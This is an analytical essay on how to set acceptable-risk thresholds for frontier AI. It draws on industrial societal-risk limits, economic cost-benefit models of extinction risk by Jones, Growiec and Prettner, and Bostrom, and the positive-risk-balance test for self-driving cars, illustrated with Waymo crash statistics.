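Schork, Lutostansky and Auvil (2012), in *Societal Risk Criteria And Pipelines*, trace the discussion of societal risk in the process industry, which includes chemical plants, to the 1970s, when the Dutch and British governments led it. Regulators still disagree widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable frequencies from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, a 100,000-fold range. The loosest figure comes from a British limit on transporting dangerous substances and the strictest from a Swiss limit on fixed installations and tunnels. An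 annual risk of 1 in 10 million would be acceptable under the British limit but 100 times the level that the Swiss one treats as unacceptable.

Part of the gap may reflect differences between the activities, such as those between a national transport network and a single tunnel. Even so, it would be misleading to say that AI should meet the standard of other dangerous industries, because the threshold could differ by several orders of magnitude depending on which industry is chosen.

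The unit used for a limit also matters. Dutch guidance measures the risk of transporting dangerous goods per kilometre. The Federal Railroad Administration review advises against this, because a long route could pass while a short one failed, even if both were expected to kill the same number of people. It recommends a limit for the whole route. AI companies could have the same problem if they measured risk per conversation. Suppose each conversation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a catastrophe. With a billion conversations a day, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a year is about 31 percent.

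### Extending the Dutch rule to everyone on Earth

Many societal limits require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be more than ten times less likely. Supporters of such limits can argue that a large accident does harm beyond the deaths themselves, because it can destroy a whole community and overwhelm the hospitals that would treat survivors. Opponents argue that each death matters equally, and that money spent on preventing one rare disaster might save more people if it were spent on preventing common accidents.

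The Dutch nuclear rule mentioned earlier limits accidents that kill at least 10 × N people to a frequency of 10^-5/N² a year. For 1,000 deaths, N is 100 and the limit is one in a billion. A plant with a one-in-100-million yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people would therefore fail. If the owner split it into ten plants far apart, each with the same chance of an accident that kills 100 people, each would pass, although the expected number of deaths would be unchanged. The rule thus makes it easier to comply by spreading a hazard out. A single AI model that runs in millions of places at once is close to the opposite of a spread-out hazard, since one flaw could cause harm everywhere.

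The table extends the Dutch rule to the death of everyone on Earth and compares it with a limit that falls only in proportion to the number of deaths.

| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit, Dutch rule (10^-5/N²) | Yearly limit, in proportion (10^-5/N) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^-5 | 10^-5 |
| 1,000 | 10^-9 | 10^-7 |
| 1 million | 10^-15 | 10^-10 |
| 8 billion | 1.6 × 10^-23 | 1.3 × 10^-14 |

For 8 billion deaths, N is 800 million. Dividing 10^-5 by N gives a limit of about 1.3 × 10^-14 per year, or once in 80 trillion years. Dividing by N again gives 1.6 × 10^-23. The choice of slope therefore changes the limit for extinction by a factor of 800 million, compared with a factor of 100 for 1,000 deaths.

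Nobody could show from experience that an AI system met either limit. After T years without an accident, an analyst can say with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly rate is below about 3/T, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Supporting the looser limit would take 240 trillion years without an accident, more than 17,000 times the age of the universe.

A theoretical argument could not show that a system meets these limits either. Suppose a company had a safety proof with only a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a serious mistake, which is far more reliable than any safety argument for a complex system. If such a mistake meant a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction, the possibility of a mistake alone would create a yearly risk of 10^-12. That is 80 times the looser limit and about 64 billion times the Dutch one.

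A regulator who adopted either number would in effect ban frontier AI. People who want a ban should argue for it openly rather than base it on a formula designed for power station accidents. The chart of acceptable societal risk in the Federal Railroad Administration review stops at 10,000 deaths. Extending such a line to 8 billion assumes that a judgment about local disasters still holds when 800,000 times as many people die.

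### What makes a limit enforceable

Limits in older industries work because regulators can check, at least roughly, whether they are met. Aviation has the best data, since the United States alone has tens of thousands of flights a day, enough for analysts to estimate the accident rate accurately. For rarer events, engineers break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. For example, the chance that a tank car explodes is the chance of an accident, times the chance that an accident releases gas, times the chance that the released gas ignites. Engineers can estimate the first number from accident records and the other two from models and experiments.

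Engineers assessing a new technology can sometimes borrow data from an older industry. When they assessed hydrogen refuelling stations, they had no failure records for the equipment, so they started with leak rates from the oil and gas industry and updated them as hydrogen data arrived. AI developers could do something similar for cybercrime, which has a long record of attacks and losses. But they have no comparable industry to borrow from when estimating the risk of losing control over an AI system.

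Stable designs also help these industries set fixed limits. A reactor or an airliner stays in service for decades, and engineers know how its parts fail. Koessler and colleagues say that experts still have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail, and companies replace their models within months.

Regulators in these industries also have power over the operator. Behrens and Özcan write that a nuclear company needs a licence to build, run or dismantle a plant. The company must prove that the plant is safe, undergo regular inspections, and update its safety analysis when it changes the plant or learns something new. Neither the European nor the Californian rules for AI require a licence before release.

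Frontier AI has plenty of data on minor failures and almost none on catastrophes. Company evaluations and outside reviewers such as METR provide partial inspection, and its designs don't stay in use for long. Inspection is the easiest of these to improve, because a legislature can create a licensing system but not decades of accident records.

Fixed limits are easier to apply to AI that does one defined job. Khlaaf and West argue that AI in weapons and critical infrastructure should meet the limits that already apply to those systems. This is reasonable for a model that controls a valve, for example, because a tester can count its mistakes per hour. An industrial standard in Zamalloa-Chion's list already sets such limits for electronic safety systems in continuous use, ranging from one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours to one per 100 million hours. But a general-purpose model has no single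 job to test, and its worst outcomes may also depend on what a malicious user decides to do, which component failure rates do not capture.

### Using a limit to design safeguards

A limit that nobody can verify may still help a company decide what to build. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals this way, mostly to judge whether plants in general need new protections. Their core-damage objective resembles an AI capability threshold, because both replace a harm that is hard to estimate with an earlier event that is easier to check.

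This invented example shows how a risk threshold could produce a capability threshold. A regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts estimate that one group attempts such an attack every ten years, that the group would use the model, and that its chance of success without the model would be 1 percent. The model may then raise the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, since 0.1 attempts a year times 0.001 is 1 in 10,000. A model that would raise it by more needs safeguards. If the safeguards stop nine groups in ten from getting help, the limit rises to 1 percentage point.

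The example also exposes two weaknesses. If groups make one attempt a year, the true added risk is ten times the limit, and no test of the model would reveal the mistake. The permitted increase may also be too small to measure. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.1 percent, a trial would need about 160,000 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent would take about 2,300 in each group, still far more than a company could easily recruit for a realistic test.

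Companies might also choose inputs that produce a low estimate. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among separate assessors. For example, one could judge how much a model helps with planning an attack and another how much it helps with acquiring the agent. No single assessor could then easily steer the total. The researchers also suggest that crossing a limit could trigger extra tests or a report to the regulator instead of an automatic ban, so that errors in the estimate would have less serious consequences.

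A fixed limit can settle a decision despite deep uncertainty when every credible estimate falls on the same side of it. In the invented disagreement described earlier, one group of experts put the chance of catastrophe in a model's first year at 0.12 percent and the other put it at 11 percent. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of death is the same as the chance of the catastrophe. The two estimates are then 12 times and 1,100 times Britain's ceiling of 1 in 10,000, so a regulator who applied that ceiling would not need to decide which group was right. But if a third group made a credible case for 1 in 100,000, the limit would fall between the estimates, and the regulator would have to choose whom to believe.

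## Weighing expected benefits against expected harms

A fixed limit doesn't account for the benefits people lose when a regulator rejects a technology. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis consider this a serious fault, because rejecting a technology can also lead to deaths. If a new drug would save 1,000 people a year, a regulator who spends two extra years looking for side effects lets 2,000 people die. These deaths are as real as deaths from a side effect, though harder to trace to the regulator's decision. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He argues that never building it would also be dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he expects that a superintelligent system could find cures for many of these.

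Supporters also like that outsiders can check the reasoning. An official who simply calls a risk acceptable may be making the same trade-off, but nobody else can see what value the official placed on a life or how likely they thought a disaster was. A written analysis includes both numbers, so a critic can change either one and see whether the decision changes.

The method adds up gains and losses across everyone, so it does not protect each person the way a limit on individual risk does. A regulator can combine the two by first applying such a limit and then weighing costs and benefits among the options that meet it.

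### The steps of the method

Suppose a health agency has to decide about an AI system that diagnoses heart disease. An analyst would work through the decision in this order:

1. List the options. The agency can approve the system now, approve it after a two-year trial, or refuse it.
2. Describe the outcomes. The system would prevent 1,000 deaths a year for ten years, after which something better would replace it. It might also have a hidden fault that would kill 20,000 people in the first year. The trial would find the fault in time for the developer to fix it, but it would cost $500 million and use up two of the ten years.
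3. Estimate the probabilities. Engineers put the chance of the fault at 5 percent, so immediate approval has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths.
4. Convert everything to one unit, usually money.
5. Discount benefits and costs that arrive later.
6. Change the assumptions and see whether the best option changes.

The fourth step requires a value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments will pay for small reductions in the risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The economist Charles Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US agencies routinely use about $10 million or more when they set safety policy. An agency using $10 million would favour a $50 million rule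 if it prevented ten deaths but reject it if it prevented only three.

If a life is valued at $10 million, the cost of the hospital trial is equivalent to 50 deaths. Approving the system immediately saves a net 9,000 lives on average, and approving it after the trial saves the equivalent of 7,950, so the agency should approve it now.

Discounting gives later benefits less weight, because people prefer to have them sooner and because money invested today would grow. At 3 percent a year, a benefit that arrives in thirty years counts for about 41 percent of its full value. Discounting hardly matters in the hospital case, because the options differ only in the first two years. The value placed on a life hardly matters either, because most of the harms and benefits are deaths caused or prevented. The chance of the fault matters far more. The trial becomes the better option when that chance is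 above about 10 percent, or above about 5 percent if the fault would kill 40,000 people instead of 20,000. The agency should therefore spend its time finding out how likely and how deadly the fault is.

The Covid-19 pandemic shows the method applied to a whole country. According to Jones, Americans responded to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent by cutting back their economic activity enough to lose nearly 4 percent of GDP. With GDP at about $85,000 a person, the loss was about $3,400 each. At $10 million a life, that loss was worth bearing if the precautions prevented about one death for every 3,000 people, or about 110,000 deaths nationwide. The disease killed 1.3 million Americans despite the precautions. Most of the dead were old, however, so an analyst who valued years of life instead of lives would require the precautions to prevent more deaths. In 2020, when the mortality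 rate looked closer to 0.44 percent, Jones and two colleagues estimated that society would be willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

The value of a statistical life is estimated from what people pay to avoid small risks, and it becomes less reliable for large ones. Few people could pay $10 million to escape certain death. Economists who study extinction therefore use a utility function, a formula for how much well-being people get from each level of consumption, and set its parameters to match what people pay to avoid small risks today.

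### How much extinction risk faster growth would justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone, and asks how long people should use it. Using it for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the hazard rate. If the utility of death is zero, expected welfare is proportional to

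e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀ × e^(gT).

One more year of use brings a chance δ of losing everything that life is worth, u(c). It also brings extra consumption of g × c, and each unit of that is worth u′(c), the utility of one more unit. The extra year is worthwhile as long as

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, about five times the historical American rate, the right side is 10 when the hazard is 1 percent a year, and people should use the AI, but it falls to 5 when the hazard is 2 percent, and they should shut the AI down immediately. The cut-off hazard is 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year.

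This rule turns a hazard estimate into a decision, but it does not settle the hypothetical dispute between two groups of experts described earlier, because one group's estimate is far below the cut-off and the other's is about seven times it.

How quickly extra income loses its value affects the point at which people should stop, but not the hazard at which they should refuse to start. As people become richer, another dollar matters less to them and their lives become worth more in dollars. Eventually a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, and further growth no longer justifies the danger. Economists use curvature, or relative risk aversion, to measure how quickly extra income loses its value. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before when curvature is 1 and a quarter as much when it is 2. A curvature of 1 is also called log utility, because well-being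 then rises with the logarithm of consumption.

In Jones's model, people with log utility (a curvature of 1) who face a 1 percent annual risk of extinction use the AI for 40 years. Their consumption rises 55-fold, and they accept a total extinction risk of 33 percent. With a curvature of 2, they stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk has reached 4 percent. With a curvature of 3, they accept a total risk of only 2 percent. When the curvature is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption would not justify a large gamble.

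Jones calls the two hazard rates "completely made up", and the model is deliberately simple. For example, it leaves out the growth that would happen without AI, which makes AI look more attractive. It also treats everyone as average, but a single threshold would be too strict for some people or too loose for others. With a curvature of 2, the same formula gives a maximum acceptable starting hazard of 4 percent a year for someone with half the average consumption and about 0.8 percent for someone with twice the average.

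The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask a similar question about a single gamble. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suppose that AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. Either it shares human goals and the economy grows by 30 percent a year, or it does not and everyone dies immediately. Without the takeover, growth continues at 1.75 percent. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare should accept the gamble if

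(1 − p) × W(AI) > W(no AI),

where p is the chance of extinction and W is total welfare over time, discounted at 3 percent a year. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − W(no AI)/W(AI). It is 45 percent with log utility, 0.28 percent with a curvature of 1.5 and about 0.001 percent with a curvature of 2. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic and conclude that AI of this kind should go ahead only if the risk is below 0.28 percent.

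Growiec and Prettner's tolerance for risk falls much faster than Jones's as the curvature of utility rises, mainly because they value life differently. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six years' consumption whatever the curvature. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, subsistence would cost one dollar a year. With a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, roughly 70 times Jones's figure.

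The table shows how much this matters. Jones does not report a result for a curvature of 1.5, but his formula gives 8 percent. The last row repeats Growiec and Prettner's comparison using Jones's value of life, with everything else unchanged.

| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | Curvature 1 (log utility) | Curvature 1.5 | Curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones: 10 percent growth, hazard of 1 percent a year | 33% | 8% | 4% |
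| Growiec and Prettner: 30 percent growth, one-off risk | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| The same one-off risk with Jones's value of life | 59% | 16% | 8% |

This case for near-zero tolerance is weak, because few people would give up 430 years' income for one more year of life. As in Jones's results, acceptable risk still falls steeply as the curvature of the utility function rises.

Growiec and Prettner also consider a delayed catastrophe. With a curvature of 1.5, their planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. This strange result comes from discounting at 3 percent a year, which leaves everything after year 196 with only about 0.28 percent of the total weight. Losing all of it therefore counts the same as a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity in two centuries would be a terrible loss should reject that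 discount rate for this purpose.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He starts by valuing a statistical life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. That sum reflects perhaps 40 remaining years of life, so people could sensibly spread the payment out. Over twenty years, it comes to about 6 percent of GDP a year.

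This would be the right budget only if the money removed the whole risk. Jones's main case therefore assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If the extinction risk is 1 percent over the next decade, the best plan is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

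Jones calculates whether any spending to reduce the risk is worthwhile. Ten years from now, the remaining life of an average American will be worth about 120 years of consumption in today's terms. The removable risk is half of 1 percent, so removing it is worth 0.005 × 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. Jones multiplies this by the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, 0.5, and by the ten years available. The result is 3, and spending is worthwhile if the result is above 1. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the result would be 0.3, and the best budget would be zero.

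Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The extinction risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of that risk that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget for reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. One percent of GDP is about $850 a year for each American, or nearly $300 billion in total.

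These results count only people alive now. When Jones gave weight to one future generation as large as the present one, the best budget in the main case rose from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Counting all future generations would raise the stakes much further.

The weakest input is how much safety the money would buy. Jones chose a very wide range for it, but no record of past spending to prevent AI catastrophes shows that the true value lies near the middle. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, the best budget in the main case falls by more than half, to 7.2 percent. Spending hundreds of billions of dollars before anyone knew which research worked would be wasteful. The model is better used to judge one safeguard at a time. If a life is valued at $10 million, a safeguard that cut the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 would be worth $1,000 to each person,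 or about $340 billion across the United States. Even if that estimate were a hundred times too high, the safeguard would be worth more than $3 billion.

Growiec and Prettner calculate the most that people would pay for complete safety. To remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, even with log utility. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because the planner expects consumption to grow by 30 percent a year, so people would return to their present standard of living in about seven years. The result also depends less on the assumed value of life than their estimates of acceptable risk do. With Jones's value, the planner would still give up about 80 percent.

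That figure is the most it would be worth paying for complete safety, which nobody can sell, so it can't be used as the amount a government should spend. The two papers still support the same criticism of leaving the decision to companies. A developer keeps much of the profit from a model but would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a global catastrophe. Jones notes that the result without government action is almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

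### When the benefit is a longer life

Jones found that even with high curvature, which otherwise favors caution, large extinction risks could be worth taking if AI cured diseases and lowered death rates. The benefit and the harm would then both be measured in years of life. An extra decade of healthy life may be worth nearly as much as the decade before it, while a second house adds less to a rich person's life than the first one did.

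Bostrom begins with this case. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's today, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed one would kill everyone at once. If x is the chance of failure, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

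The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Bostrom also allows for a better quality of life. If life after success were both 20 years longer and twice as good, the cut-off would rise to 67 percent.

The 97 percent figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year of life now. Bostrom's later models discount future years, and the same formula can be applied to the simple choice. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the present life expectancy is worth about 18 discounted years and the longer one about 33. The cut-off drops from 97 to 44 percent, although the medical benefit is the same.

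Bostrom treats the calculation as the simplest case for two reasons. It counts only people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and he leaves possible future generations to later work. It also offers only two options, launching now or never, although people could wait while researchers made the system safer.

His timing models add that third option. Waiting has a cost, because people die in the meantime. With 40 years of life expectancy, the death rate, m₀, is 1/40 or 2.5 percent a year, and after a successful launch it would fall to m₁, which is 1/1,400. Safety research meanwhile reduces the risk of failure at a rate r. Bostrom derives the best launch date from these numbers, and it comes when the remaining risk has fallen to

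(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and research cuts it by 10 percent of its current level each year, which makes r about 0.105. The formula then gives a threshold of 19 percent, which the risk takes a little over nine years to reach. Under the simple comparison, an immediate launch would be acceptable because 50 percent is below 97 percent. Launching immediately would be better than never launching, but much worse than waiting.

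Faster safety research makes the standard stricter. If research halved the risk every year, people should wait almost four years, until the risk was about 3 percent. If it removed only 1 percent of the risk each year, they should launch at any risk below 69 percent, because too many people would die waiting for small improvements. Under the model, the most dangerous launches are therefore acceptable when safety research is failing, which makes it an uncomfortable basis for a regulator's threshold. Such a threshold would also give a developer a reason to understate how much safer a delay would make its system.

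In further models, Bostrom lets the speed of research vary. He expects research to be fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system and use it in their work. For many inputs, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. When he adds safety tests, the best launch date depends on the results, coming sooner if the system passes and later if it fails.

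Better medicine from other sources would justify a longer wait. If ordinary research raised remaining life expectancy to 100 years, the acceptable risk at launch in the example above would fall from 19 to about 8 percent. This could well happen, because less advanced AI might also speed up medical research.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or create a large enforcement system that others could abuse. People would also disagree about the best date, since the old and the sick have less time to wait than the young and healthy.

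### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The mathematician Olle Häggström's strongest objection, in *Full speed ahead!*, is that Bostrom's analysis gives no weight to people who might live in the future. Bostrom's earlier work stressed how enormous their number could be. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this part of the analysis first, because readers, especially those who run AI companies, may remember the case for moving quickly and forget its limits.

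This is partly a complaint about how people will use the paper, and Bostrom states the restriction clearly, but there is also a substantive problem. A person-affecting view can leave out people who may never exist, but it still has to count what living people care about, and many care about what happens after they die. Parents may want their children to have children, for example. Bostrom considers concern for relatives and friends and expects it roughly to balance out, because the young and the old care about each other, but that reply covers only people who are alive now.

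Häggström also objects that the calculation measures how long and how well people live, instead of what they want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a possible thousand-year life. If so, acting on the calculation would override their preferences to serve their interests. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, but a surgeon needs the patient's agreement before operating. Häggström would require consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, which raises the separate question of who may accept a risk on behalf of everyone.

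Bostrom says in a footnote that x could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch, which creates another difficulty. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years, so the launch would pass the simple test, but hardly anyone would approve of it. A defender could reply that a shared gamble is fairer than choosing victims, because everyone starts with the same chance. But the formula does not include that distinction, so the defender would have to add it.

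Bostrom's approach is still useful as a reply to people who compare AI only with a risk-free world. It shows that delaying AI means losing lives it could have saved, and that the number depends on what AI can do for medicine. It does not show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, because that figure assumes a 35-fold increase in life expectancy, no discounting and no option to wait. Changing any one of these assumptions can lower the figure by more than half.

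### From 0.001 to 97 percent

The maximum acceptable risks in these papers range from 0.001 to 97 percent. Because these figures are limits rather than forecasts, the range doesn't reflect disagreement about how dangerous AI is. It comes from different assumptions about what AI would provide, what a year of life is worth, how quickly extra income loses its value, and whether people can wait. Forecasts of the actual risk are also uncertain, which makes it harder to weigh benefits against harms.

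A regulator therefore cannot simply require benefits to exceed harms and leave the details to technical staff. Without making any arithmetic errors, a developer could cite Bostrom's simple case to defend almost any launch, and an opponent could cite Growiec and Prettner to block nearly all of them. A regulator could make it harder to pick convenient inputs by fixing the value of life, the discount rate and the list of options in advance. US agencies already do part of this by using a standard value of life.

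Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can reply that people who refuse to calculate still have to decide, and that their decision rests on the same assumptions, unstated. A written model at least lets others see which assumptions matter. For example, readers can see that Growiec and Prettner's strictest results require an implausibly high value of life, or that the option of waiting can reduce Bostrom's cut-off from 97 to 19 percent. The second finding raises a question that researchers can study, namely how much safer a system would become during a year's delay.

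This justifies using the method to examine a decision, but not to find one correct threshold. Anthropic's risk reports already have to weigh benefits against risks. A cost-benefit analysis in those reports would require the company to state how many deaths it expects its models to prevent, how much a delay would reduce the danger, and at what level of risk it would hold a model back.

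## At least as safe as a human: the test for self-driving cars

Comparing a machine with the people it would replace avoids most of the inputs that make cost-benefit results vary widely. A regulator needs two accident rates, but doesn't need a value of life, a discount rate or a forecast of economic growth. The moral case is also simple. If human drivers would kill 100 people in a city next year and driverless cars would kill 80, a regulator who keeps the cars off the road lets 20 more people die. People can prefer 80 deaths to 100 without thinking 80 is acceptable in itself.

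The idea is older than self-driving cars. French railway engineers have a rule called GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". A new transport system must carry no more total risk than an equivalent existing one. A new train may therefore have slightly more dangerous doors if better brakes offset the added risk. The standard also tends to rise over time, since each new system can become the baseline for the next. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) lists GAMAB among criteria from other industries that could help decide when an automated car is safe enough.

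In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry proposed a similar test for cars. The commission said authorities should license automated driving only if it was expected to do less harm than human drivers. It called this a positive balance of risks, and engineers now call the requirement positive risk balance. Unlike GAMAB, it requires the machine to be safer than the baseline, not just as safe, and the baseline is people, who vary in skill and sometimes drive tired or drunk.

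### Which driver, which roads and whose injuries

The average driver is the most obvious baseline, since that is who the machine would replace, but the average includes drunk and distracted people. Suppose drunk drivers cover 2 percent of all miles and cause 30 percent of deaths. Sober drivers would then have a death rate about 29 percent below average. A car that is 20 percent safer than average would be about 12 percent more dangerous than a sober driver, so a careful person who switched to it would be worse off.

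Some regulators therefore use a stricter baseline. Cieslik and colleagues describe one, a model of a "competent and careful" driver in a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping. The model is used to separate crashes that such a driver could prevent from those that nobody could. This baseline is harder to measure because police count crashes, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

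The choice of roads can matter even more. According to Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on comparable streets in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A driverless car with three injury crashes per million miles would be far safer than human drivers in San Francisco but more dangerous than those in Phoenix. If its developer compared it with a national average, people in either city would learn little about whether it was safer than local drivers.

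The test also requires choosing which harms to count. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) says that developers usually compare death rates, but a fuller comparison would also cover major and minor injuries and perhaps property damage. A car could do better on one measure and worse on another, for example by braking so sharply that it avoids deadly collisions but causes more whiplash.

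A fall in total deaths can also hide a transfer of risk. Suppose 60 people in cars and 40 pedestrians die each year, and driverless cars change these figures to 30 and 50. Total deaths fall by 20 percent, but pedestrian deaths rise by 25 percent. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) point out in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that developers have a reason to make this trade, because their customers are the passengers, who want a car that protects them whatever the risk to others.

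The transfer of risk can be very subtle. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, describes a patent for a car that, when driving between a large truck and a small car, moves away from the truck because hitting it would be worse. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without having been asked. The German commission also considered who bears the risk, not only the total harm, and held that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

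Driverless cars may replace public transport as well as human driving. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that public transport is much safer than human-driven cars. If robotaxis attract people who would have taken the bus, road deaths could rise even if each robotaxi is safer than a human-driven car.

### How many miles it takes

Once a regulator has chosen a baseline, a company has to drive enough miles to show that its cars meet it. The formula used earlier for years without an accident also works for miles. If deaths are independent of one another, then after n miles without a death we can be 95 percent confident that the death rate is no higher than about 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100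 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that a company would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

One death during the test raises the upper bound to 4.74/n, which increases the distance the fleet must drive to about 435 million miles. Three deaths increase it to about 710 million miles.

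Proving a modest improvement takes much longer still. Over ten billion miles, human drivers would cause about 109 deaths, and cars that were 20 percent safer would cause about 87. Chance alone can easily move either figure by ten, so even ten billion miles would barely be enough to tell the two apart.

Koopman and Wagner add that a company would in principle have to repeat the exercise after every software update, because the earlier miles tested different software. They also worry about rare hazards that a test fleet never encounters. If there were 100 different hazards, each causing a fatal crash once in ten billion miles, together they would cause one about every 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. A fleet that drove ten million test miles would have a 90 percent chance of encountering none of them.

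No company can therefore prove before deployment that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The evidence has to come either from the deployment it was supposed to justify or from injuries and minor crashes, which happen often enough to measure.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The table compares how many crashes Waymo had with how many human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance, regardless of who was at fault.

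| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The comparison group is everyone who drives in the same areas, including drunk and distracted people. Waymo weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. It also increases the human count of injury crashes, because people do not report about 32 percent of them to the police. The company's conclusion does not depend on this adjustment, since without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82.

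Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, checked the claim with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had sent to the federal government and assessed whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. They judged 78 percent of the crashes across all companies too minor for a police call. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers.

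The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, and a 4 percent increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes in San Francisco is a 90 percent reduction. The two San Francisco figures count different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgments about what people would report may explain the lower one. The baseline is another likely cause, because Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city, where crashes are probably more frequent.

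The independent study's results are also much less certain for people outside the car. It found one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. For cyclists, the results are consistent with anything from 62 percent below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Results for both groups look much better in Waymo's newer, larger dataset, but nobody had repeated the IIHS analysis on it when the study came out in July.

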